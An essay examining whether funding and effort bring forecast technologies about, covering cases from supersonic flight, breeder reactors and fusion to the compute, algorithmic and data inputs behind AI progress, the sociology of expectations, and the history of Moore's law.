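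Money was enough to build Concorde but not to bring about the expected age of supersonic travel. Only British Airways and Air France flew it in regular service under their own names for long, with 14 aircraft between them. It burned a great deal of fuel, most travellers could not afford the fares, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most inhabited land. The American airliner was to be larger and faster, so it might have done better. But it would have had the same problem with sonic booms, and I doubt the public lost much when it was cancelled.

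### Money spent without the expected result

In the 1970s the US Congress regarded the fast breeder reactor, along with solar power and fusion, as a leading candidate for the country's main long-term energy source. A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes by converting a common form of uranium that ordinary reactors mostly leave unused. Governments spent heavily on breeders for decades. France connected a full-size one, Superphénix, to the grid in 1986 and closed it in the late 1990s after repeated faults and long stoppages. Japan's Monju leaked sodium coolant in 1995 and hardly ran again. It had long been a candidate for closure when the government gave it up in 2016.

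Breeder reactors exist, and Russia runs some that supply electricity, but their advocates misjudged the demand for them. They expected uranium to run short as nuclear power spread. Instead, countries built fewer nuclear power stations than planned, partly because construction costs rose, and uranium stayed cheap enough that few electricity companies needed to breed their own fuel. More research could have made breeders more reliable, but it would not have made uranium scarce.

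In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for research on hydrogen cars and hoped that a child born that year would drive one as their first car. Toyota and Hyundai later sold hydrogen cars that work, but drivers need hydrogen filling stations, and companies have little reason to build them when so few people own the cars. Drivers of battery cars could charge them from sockets they already had at home. Battery cars improved quickly and took most of the market that hydrogen cars were expected to win.

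Predictions about driverless cars were wrong mostly about timing. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects several of them. In 2015 a newspaper predicted in a headline that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. A year later another outlet predicted ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Several car companies set 2020 as their target, and in 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's head, promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. None of this had happened when Mitchell wrote.

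Her explanation is that people misjudge which tasks are difficult. Walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone feels easy because we do it without thinking, so we naturally assume it will be easy to automate. Systems that learn from examples can also fail unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, and such situations are common on city streets. Companies might still have missed the date if they had bought more cars and hired more engineers in 2016.

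But investment in driverless cars continued after 2020, and the technology partly arrived. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. It runs a taxi service in selected areas, whereas the forecasts were about cars that ordinary people would own and could send almost anywhere. Still, calling driverless cars a failed technology in 2021 would have been premature, and the same may be true of fusion today.

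Investors do not always withdraw when a promised technology is late. Mitchell quotes a 1984 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who imagined that autonomous vehicles would fail to appear, every start-up would collapse, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. Autonomous vehicles did miss their promised 2020 arrival, but investment in AI kept growing.

### Permission withheld

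Katja Grace lists technologies that she thinks people have slowed out of caution, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and several kinds of medical research. The list is her guess at what would have been valuable, and it mixes technologies that people delayed with ones they stopped. Fracking, for instance, now produces much of America's oil and gas. Three of her medical examples are closer to technologies that never arrived.

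One such technology is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that causes sore throats and sometimes leads to fatal heart disease. Grace writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The FDA had some reason for caution, since a few children who received an experimental vaccine in the 1960s had gone on to develop rheumatic fever, the disease it was meant to prevent. Researchers have been free to run trials for about twenty years, but there is still no licensed vaccine. The ban may well have delayed a vaccine by many years, but little commercial interest and the number of different strains have also held it back.

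Grace's other two examples are human cloning and the editing of human embryos. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and many people expected a human clone to follow. Many countries banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a human clone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, making changes they could pass on to their children. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

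Grace finds it notable that countries have hardly pursued such editing, even without an explicit agreement between them, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. That benefit is doubtful, because most traits that a government might want depend on many genes with small effects, and the government would have to wait twenty years for the children to grow up. Cloning is also dangerous to the clone, since many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. The law and the difficulty of the work both discourage people from trying, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. He Jiankui's experiment shows that for embryo editing the obstacle was not simply that nobody knew how to attempt it.

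Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has gathered many more cases of what he calls technological restraint, and describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust over an enemy.

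Fear of the technology explains only some of these cases. Maas attributes others to political infighting, cost or legal confusion. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. French hovertrains failed because of conflicts of interest among the state's elite. Maas concludes that people's decisions mattered even when a technology was workable and attractive.

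Some of the Verfassungsblog essay's explanations are open to challenge. Electric cars were as popular as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, and the essay says they declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suspects that batteries were the real problem. He points to a graph showing that the energy batteries store for their size or weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If electric cars in 1910 could not go far enough, their makers needed better battery chemistry, and changing buyers' ideas about masculinity would not have helped much. The appeal of touring fits both explanations, since a weak battery rules out long trips.

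### Why forecasters were wrong

In *Failed technology futures* (2000), Geels and Smit examine old forecasts of how information and communication technology would change traffic and transport. They identify seven common pitfalls. In *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)* (2009), Anderson and Stoneman draw on this and later work to give three main reasons why forecasts fail. Forecasters rely too much on technological determinism, understand social change poorly, and assume that progress will continue along a straight line.

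The cases above contain all three mistakes. Breeder advocates assumed that electricity demand and uranium prices would keep rising. Supporters of supersonic flight focused on speed and gave too little thought to the people living under the flight path. Von Braun's timetable for Mars made sense only if the government's willingness to spend was as steady as the improvement in rockets.

Geels and Smit also argue that because forecasts help shape a technology's development, early promises tend to be sweeping and later ones more sober. An inventor who needs backing has a reason to promise a lot. Once the money has arrived and engineers have met the difficulties, the same people can be more modest. If this is right, a failed early promise is poor evidence of what its author privately expected, because it was partly meant to attract investment.

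ERDA's plan fits this description fairly well. The office that offered Congress an earlier date for a larger budget was also the one that would receive the money. This is a reason not to treat the dates as independent estimates, though it doesn't make them dishonest.

Some forecasts are also self-defeating. *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union's security research institute (EUISS) of its own mistaken predictions, calls a change in policy "perhaps the best way to be wrong". The review found six causes of mistaken predictions, including fear, hope and lack of knowledge.

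### Cases that nobody recorded

No one has a complete list of expected technologies that never arrived. There are hearings, contracts and newspaper stories about a cancelled programme on the scale of the American airliner, but probably no record of an idea that a research director quickly turned down. Maas therefore thinks his survey may understate how often people have held a technology back. His preliminary list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed further investigation.

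He also warns that historians can underestimate how often governments held back, because they misread the cases they do find. When a government gives up a promising weapon because of its risks, people later assume that the weapon would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could have worked.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame a lack of money. Almost any abandoned project lost its funding at some point, but the funders may have stopped paying because the engineers were making no progress. If a company spends $10 million on a perpetual motion machine and then closes the laboratory, the project ended for lack of funds, but another $10 million would not have made the machine work. The missing records are not evidence for either side, because they include hopeless ideas as well as good ones that nobody tried.

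People use counterfactual histories for two purposes, which is part of the trouble. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, published in Technology's Stories, distinguishes causal reasoning about what might have happened from critical reasoning, which uses the path not taken to question the present order. "We could have had fusion by now" is usually both a complaint about governments and a claim about engineering. Someone who agrees with the complaint can still want separate evidence for the engineering claim.

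Fusion is one of the better cases because the planners wrote down the budgets and dates in advance. In 2000, people could therefore judge whether the programme had been underfunded against those budgets, rather than against a standard invented afterwards. A fairer test than any list of famous failures would be to take all the serious forecasts made in a certain year, record each forecaster's cost estimate, and follow every forecast, including the forgotten ones.

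### What was necessary and what was sufficient

The best evidence that effort is necessary comes from projects that were working when their funding ended. The nuclear rocket engines had run on test stands before development stopped. Supersonic flight is stronger evidence than the rockets, because Britain and France kept funding it and got an airliner, while the United States stopped and got none. Fusion is weaker evidence, because a reactor might have been impossible to build on any budget Congress would have considered.

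These cases also count against the stronger determinist claim that somebody will always supply the effort. In the fifty years since the United States gave up its nuclear rocket, no other country has flown one to Mars, and most of the people who expected to see such a flight have died. One could reply that another country will do it eventually, but the delay has already been long.

Whether effort is sufficient depends on what we expect it to produce. The funded projects usually did produce working machines, including breeder reactors that bred fuel, cars that ran on hydrogen and an airliner that crossed the Atlantic in under four hours. But supersonic tickets stayed expensive, and the uranium shortage that would have justified breeders never came. Most of the forecasts were that a technology would come into wide use, which also requires that people will buy it at a price sellers can afford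 to charge, and that nothing better appears in the meantime. These cases may also slightly overstate how often money produces a working machine, since a project that spends billions and produces nothing is less likely to become famous.

Fusion also shows that belief in a technology does not reliably bring funding. Rowberg read 42 years of congressional reports and found that Congress never seriously questioned the value of fusion as an eventual source of energy. Yet the budget rose during the energy crisis of the 1970s and fell in the following decades. Congress apparently still expected fusion to work one day, but no longer felt it needed fusion soon once oil was cheap again.

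## How much of AI progress is bought with money and labour

Language models improve when developers train them with more compute, better methods or better data. Most of this costs money, but a company can buy more chips far more reliably than it can generate good ideas by spending more. The share of AI progress that people have bought therefore depends on how much each input contributed, and on whether the ideas also required spending.

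### The inputs and how fast they grow

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over the same period, the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year. Together, these two increases would multiply training compute by 5.2 a year, close to the estimated growth. The match is rough because the periods differ, but measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better value from chips for the rest.

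Some of the extra spending pays for running the chips longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months probably make no economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, they will need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

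*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gathers estimates for most of the other inputs. The table combines these estimates with Epoch AI's.

| Input | Recent growth | Can a developer simply buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 5× a year | Yes |
| Chip performance per dollar | About 1.5× a year | No, but chip makers pay for the research out of their sales |
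| Algorithmic progress | Estimates mostly between 2× and 10× a year | No, only the staff and experiments that may produce it |
| Data | No reliable figure | Mostly |
| Total staff at frontier companies | 2× to 3× a year, 2023–2025 | Yes |
| Compute for experiments | No direct figure; total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3× a year | Yes |

Labour is a smaller expense than hardware, though not a trivial one. Leaving out pay in shares, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts research staff at 22 to 33 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model and computing hardware at 60 to 74 per cent. The staff figure includes people who do no research.

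### What more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. It gives each possible word a probability, and its error, or "loss", is high when the actual next word had a low probability. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls roughly as training compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and each further cut of 11 per cent takes another tenfold increase. If the price of compute stays the same, a developer who paid $1 million for the first model would pay $10 million for the second and $100 million for the third. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

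Later researchers kept the shape of the curve but revised the numbers. Kaplan's group had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, a rule now called "Chinchilla" scaling after the model they trained. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work that found Kaplan's group went wrong partly because they experimented on small models and left some of the parameters out of their count.

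Researchers also now subtract a floor from the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the loss above this floor falls as compute to the power −0.093. They give Hoffmann's exponent as −0.154, from different data and a different way of dividing up the text. Ten times the compute would therefore remove 19 or 30 per cent of the loss above the floor, so returns still diminish, but less steeply than the 2020 figure suggests.

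A small fall in loss can be a large gain in usefulness because the loss is an average over every word, including the ones that hardly matter. Suppose a model writes a 50-word solution to a sum, ending in a one-word answer, and its chance of getting that answer right rises from 10 to 90 per cent. If the other 49 words are no easier to predict, the average loss falls by only 0.04, or about 1.5 per cent of a loss of 3, even though the model is right nine times as often.

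METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more practical measure called the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each developed using nearly the same methods throughout. It estimates that the time horizon rises as training compute to the power 0.454. Ten times the compute would therefore let a model handle tasks 2.8 times as long, although two families are not much to generalise from.

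### Does algorithmic progress come free?

Once someone publishes a better method, others can copy it without paying the inventor, so if better methods had produced most AI progress, developers would have had to buy less of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of about 22,000 in total. Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew by a factor of about ten million.

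More recent estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. This is the price of running a model, not training it, and the fall partly reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, cites the same study as attributing about threefold a year to better algorithms, and also cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from their time-horizon model, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

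MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a different method and estimates 16- to 60-fold progress a year. It fits a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Many of those models came from developers who were following a leader. A follower can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, but only after someone has paid to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute.

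In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho puts his best guess at tenfold a year for all training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also accepts a serious criticism, that his 2024 estimate assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could make the rate as much as nine times slower.

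If training compute grows fivefold a year and Ho's best guess is right, better methods and data account for 59 per cent of the growth in effective compute, again measured in doublings. His range allows anything from 30 to 71 per cent, so nobody can give a precise breakdown of AI progress by input.

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of this share, whatever its size, depends on buying more compute. They took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, far below 22,000.

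They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2023 gave an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage, and switching to Chinchilla scaling multiplied the gain by a further 3.7. Those two changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain they could reconstruct, counted in doublings.

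Suppose a developer adopts one fixed Transformer design, adds one improvement that always halves the compute it needs, and then keeps buying chips but discovers nothing more. Its algorithms will not improve at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, but they will seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM of the same year, because a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on old designs may therefore include gains that came from buying more compute rather than from new ideas.

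The extrapolation is the weak point, because Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Ho objects that an earlier version of the work extended its curves across five orders of magnitude of compute. The total also changed between versions, from over 20,000-fold at the largest scale to 3,360-fold for 2023. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, so the gap could be narrower than it looks. Ho's 2024 study looked for this kind of dependence on scale in historical models and judged it negligible. The direct experiments seem to me the better evidence on whether the effect exists, but not on how large it is today.

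Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have a lot of compute. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well with little compute.

### The bill for data and experiments

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better training text. Developers trained early models on badly filtered web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, generate synthetic examples and pay people to produce or label others. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such work, at around $1 billion each, most of it from large AI laboratories. Ho finds Millidge's argument plausible, but notes that some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found very fast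 progress.

Researching new methods also costs money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with what it cost to train the models they released.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
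| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder paid for experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released, and other research. Some of it paid for time when chips sat idle, which happens more during experiments than during a final training run. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are based on stock-market filings and rough estimates of training costs, but all three companies spent at least three times as much on other research compute as on the finished models.

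If followers could copy ideas without effort, they should be able to skip most experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that both companies still have to pay for experiments despite borrowing ideas, because a follower has to find out which ideas work.

This spending shows that companies think experiments are worth the money, but not that each dollar produces an idea. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to estimate how far researchers and experimental compute can replace each other.

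### Graphics chips and small teams

Much of the technology behind AI came from people who were not trying to advance AI. Graphics chips became good at doing many simple calculations at once because video game players paid for better pictures. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously. They used two gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each, and training took less than a week. Five years later, the eight people who wrote the Google paper introducing the Transformer trained their largest model on eight chips in three and a half days.

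The gaming cards show that AI could advance without much effort aimed at AI, but the cards themselves took effort to develop. Players spent billions of dollars on them, and chip makers spent part of that money on research. The solar industry got the same kind of help from chip makers' rejected silicon.

The cards are, however, a counterexample to the claim that belief in AI causes the investment, because gamers would have bought them even if everyone had thought neural networks were a dead end.

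AI development no longer depends on this kind of help. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as AlexNet needed. Chip makers now design their most expensive processors for AI companies, which pay for them.

A better objection is that important ideas have come from small teams, so more money may not bring the next one any sooner. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and it isn't obvious that ten times as many researchers in 2010 would have found the Transformer by 2011. But counting only the team that succeeded leaves out everyone who worked on designs that failed, and nobody knew in advance which team would succeed.

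The Transformer also became far more valuable once companies had paid for enough compute to exploit it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers may need a lot of compute even to recognise a good idea.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model to estimate how much progress would slow if companies bought compute less quickly. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last, as in the work on research productivity. Steady algorithmic progress then requires steady growth in the compute for experiments. If that compute and training compute both grow at a rate *g*, the time horizon eventually grows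 at

γ(1 + r)g

Here *γ* is the exponent of 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models, and *r* is the growth in algorithmic efficiency from each one per cent of growth in experimental compute. Another study estimates *r* at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Halving *g*, the growth of compute, halves the growth of the time horizon, because *g* multiplies everything else.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in 2025, compute growth slows from about 2028. If AI progress slows with it, models would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because models have further to go when the slowdown begins.

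The exact proportion depends on assuming that experimental compute alone limits algorithmic research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. When they assumed that returns to compute fall as models grow, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, METR also expects limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, but thinks extra investment in algorithms would partly offset this.

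Later results fit the model less well. The model assumes that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though in March it lowered some recent measurements by up to a fifth. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. The better data cost money too, but a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed the improvement.

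### Whether AI can supply the effort itself

The slowdown model also assumes that AI systems do not take over the research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, ask whether that has begun to happen on a scale that matters. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

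Better algorithms make a more capable model, the model helps with research, and the research produces better algorithms. Like the loop of expectation and investment, this loop sustains acceleration only if the strengths of its links multiply to more than 1. The return to research effort comes out at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. With those values, the loop sustains acceleration only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

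Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by about 9 per cent for each point a model's score improves. Anthropic's engineers reported that its model Claude made them four times as productive in 2026. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI, so the estimate spreads the whole fourfold gain over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores it. That gives 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, and a faster engineer may still have to wait for compute.

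The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The loop would then already sustain itself on the engineers' figure, but not on the gains of 1.4- to 2-fold that technical workers reported in a METR survey, which amount to at most 4.4 per cent a point. The conclusion that AI is not yet accelerating its own progress without outside help is therefore reasonable but far from secure.

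An experiment by METR suggests how the loop could stall. It compared how well people and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human labour diminished less. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

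Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower feedback loop, in which a better model increases its developer's budget and the developer buys more compute, data and labour. They have no good estimate of the loop's strength. AI companies get most of their budgets from outside investors rather than from sales, so how much money a better model brings in depends largely on what those investors expect the next model to do.

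## How a promise becomes a research plan, and the case of Moore's law

Like AI companies today, earlier technology developers did research with money from people who expected it to succeed. Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how statements about a technology's future affect the people who hear them, mostly leaving aside whether the forecasts are accurate. They call this work the sociology of expectations. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose studying how people use forecasts to raise money, coordinate their work and cope with uncertainty, instead of trying to predict the future.

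### From promise to specification

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of technology, gave the field its best-known model, the promise-requirement cycle. It starts when someone, usually a researcher or engineer, says that a technology could do something valuable. The promise is vague at this stage, which helps because a ministry and a company can each read their own needs into it.

If a ministry accepts the promise, it puts the technology on its agenda and has to decide what to pay for, so it asks how well the technology must work, at what cost and by when. The answers become requirements that researchers agree to meet when they take the money. The money also gives them a protected space, in which they can work for some years without having to sell anything. Good results allow a more precise promise and a new round of funding, while poor results make the sponsor harder to persuade.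 Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, note that repeated rounds can narrow the gap between the promise and the technology, but do not always do so. A sponsor may wait ten years to find out whether the technology works.

In 1998 Van Lente and Rip published a study of membranes, which are thin sheets that let some substances through and hold others back. Engineers used membranes to take salt out of seawater, hospitals used them to clean the blood of patients with kidney failure, and dairies used them to concentrate whey. These users had little reason to think of one another as colleagues. Then researchers and officials began to describe "membrane technology" in reports as a single field with a great future, although it did not yet have its own budget. They did so partly because a membrane can separate a mixture without boiling it, which saves energy. In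 the 1980s the Dutch government paid for a national research programme with themes and targets, and researchers who wanted its money described their work in those terms.

Nanotechnology followed a similar course. Borup and Konrad describe it as an umbrella term that drew together existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry, and they add that some of the scientists grouped under the term found it confining.

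The Dutch promise attracted a sponsor and let people who had never met coordinate, because each could see what the others were likely to work on. Outsiders had to respond too. Once there is a national membrane programme, a chemical company has to decide whether to join, and if it stays out, its managers may have to explain why to the board. Van Lente wrote that a technological promise can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

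The case is evidence that a promise can determine which researchers get money and what they call their work. It doesn't show that membranes improved faster than they would have without the promise. Membranes already worked in hospitals and desalination plants, so the ministry may have accepted the promise because it was well founded.

### The rise and fall of Dutch biogas

Frank Geels and Rob Raven traced the development of Dutch biogas from 1973 to 2003. Bacteria in a closed tank, called a digester, break down manure and give off methane, which a farmer can burn for heat or electricity. After the 1973 oil crisis, supporters promoted digesters as a source of cheap energy for farms. Many early digesters broke down or produced too little gas, and when energy prices fell in the 1980s, farmers had little reason to persist.

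Interest in biogas returned later in the decade, this time because Dutch farms were producing more manure than the land could absorb and the government was tightening the rules on spreading it. Biogas became part of a plan for large central plants that would process the surplus. The plants proved expensive, and hopes for them collapsed in the 1990s. Interest returned a third time when climate policy made renewable electricity worth more.

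The promise of digesters changed from energy to waste disposal to climate, while the basic process stayed the same. Failed projects helped lower expectations, but oil prices, manure rules and climate policy did much to raise them again. Progress had only a weak effect on expectations in this case, because people became hopeful again without having seen much improvement in digesters. Congress's interest in fusion similarly rose and fell with the price of oil.

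Borup and Konrad observe that an expectation may grow again after a disappointment, either unchanged or in a new form. They call this pattern a hype-disappointment cycle.

### Confidence and distance from the laboratory

Some people believe a promise more than others do. Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. In the early 1990s, genetic engineers hoped that adding human genes to pigs would stop the human immune system from rejecting the pigs' organs. A leading British company expected to begin trials on patients in 1996. But when researchers overcame the fastest and most violent form of rejection, they encountered other immune reactions. By the time of the interviews, most of the people who had shared the early optimism thought it naive.

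Brown and Michael explain who had believed what using the "certainty trough", an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who do the experiments are uncertain because they know how much can go wrong. People who use the results without producing them are more confident. Opponents and competitors are also uncertain, often for moral or commercial reasons. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory, the users are in the dip in the middle.

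Brown and Michael also asked about stem cells, which were attracting similar hopes. A biotechnology researcher predicted stem cells would run into the "same brick walls" as pig organs. A kidney surgeon who had misjudged xenotransplantation thought stem cells would progress quickly, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural and using human cells was not. The chair of a kidney patients' organisation said patients believed stem cells had overtaken pig organs.

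These few interviews illustrate the trough more than they test it. The model also doesn't easily explain scientists who do the experiments and still promise a great deal. Brown and Michael say that such scientists have two roles, speaking as entrepreneurs when raising money and as researchers at other times. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because one can classify any confident scientist as an entrepreneur.

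If this pattern holds, it matters for the promise-requirement cycle, because sponsors are in the confident middle. They hear the promise from people who gain by making it, and they do not see the failed experiments. Brown and Michael add that an entrepreneur can profit from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether the product works, and that investors and patients suffer most of the harm if it doesn't.

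The sceptical researcher also wondered whether xenotransplantation might have a second phase. Since 2022, surgeons have put gene-edited pig hearts and kidneys into a few living patients, but nobody has yet grown a patient a replacement kidney from stem cells.

### What Moore forecast

Moore's law is the most commonly cited example of a forecast that made a technology improve. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published an article in the trade journal *Electronics* that was mainly about cost. Chips then competed with circuits that workers wired together from separate parts, and customers wanted to know which was cheaper.

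Suppose a chip costs $10 to make, however many components it holds. With 50 components and 90 per cent of chips free of defects, each working component costs 22 cents. With 100 components, more chips may be defective, but if 60 per cent still work, the cost falls to 17 cents. With 200 components and only 20 per cent of chips working, it rises to 25 cents. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between, and that number increases as manufacturing improves. Moore plotted this number for recent years, found that it was doubling annually, and extended the line through his five points to 1975, when it reached about 65,000 components.

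Moore's forecast proved quite accurate. When he revised it in 1975, he attributed a little over two thirds of the past growth to larger chips and finer lines, and the rest to better use of the space on the chip. He knew that engineers were working on a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, that would leave almost no space unused. He expected that once it was on sale, better layouts would bring no further gains, and growth would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

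The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. Growth slowed almost at once instead of over five years, so chips had fewer components than Moore had forecast. He was right about the later rate of growth, however.

Other versions followed, and over a decade they give very different results.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's forecast of 1965 | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
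| Moore's forecast of 1975, for the years after 1980 | 24 months | 32-fold |
| Version common in the press since the 1990s | 18 months | About 100-fold |
| Measured density of memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months | About 25-fold |

The versions of Moore's law measure different things. Moore first used the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, and later used the number on the most complex chips on the market. Journalists often use the law to refer to computer speed.

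Moore also chose which data to include in his 1975 graph. It has no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find products from those years close to the limit of what factories could make. Leaving those years out was reasonable for a graph of that limit. But in 1977 his business partner, Robert Noyce, published the same graph in two widely read magazines as a record of how complex circuits had become. Readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth, though chips from the missing years would have fallen below the line.

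Moore also had inside knowledge, since the last point on his 1965 graph was a Fairchild chip that was not yet on sale. His record is therefore less impressive as prediction than it looks, and in the early years he often adjusted the law to fit events. From about 1980 the rate was steady for more than two decades, so the law's later success does not depend on such adjustments.

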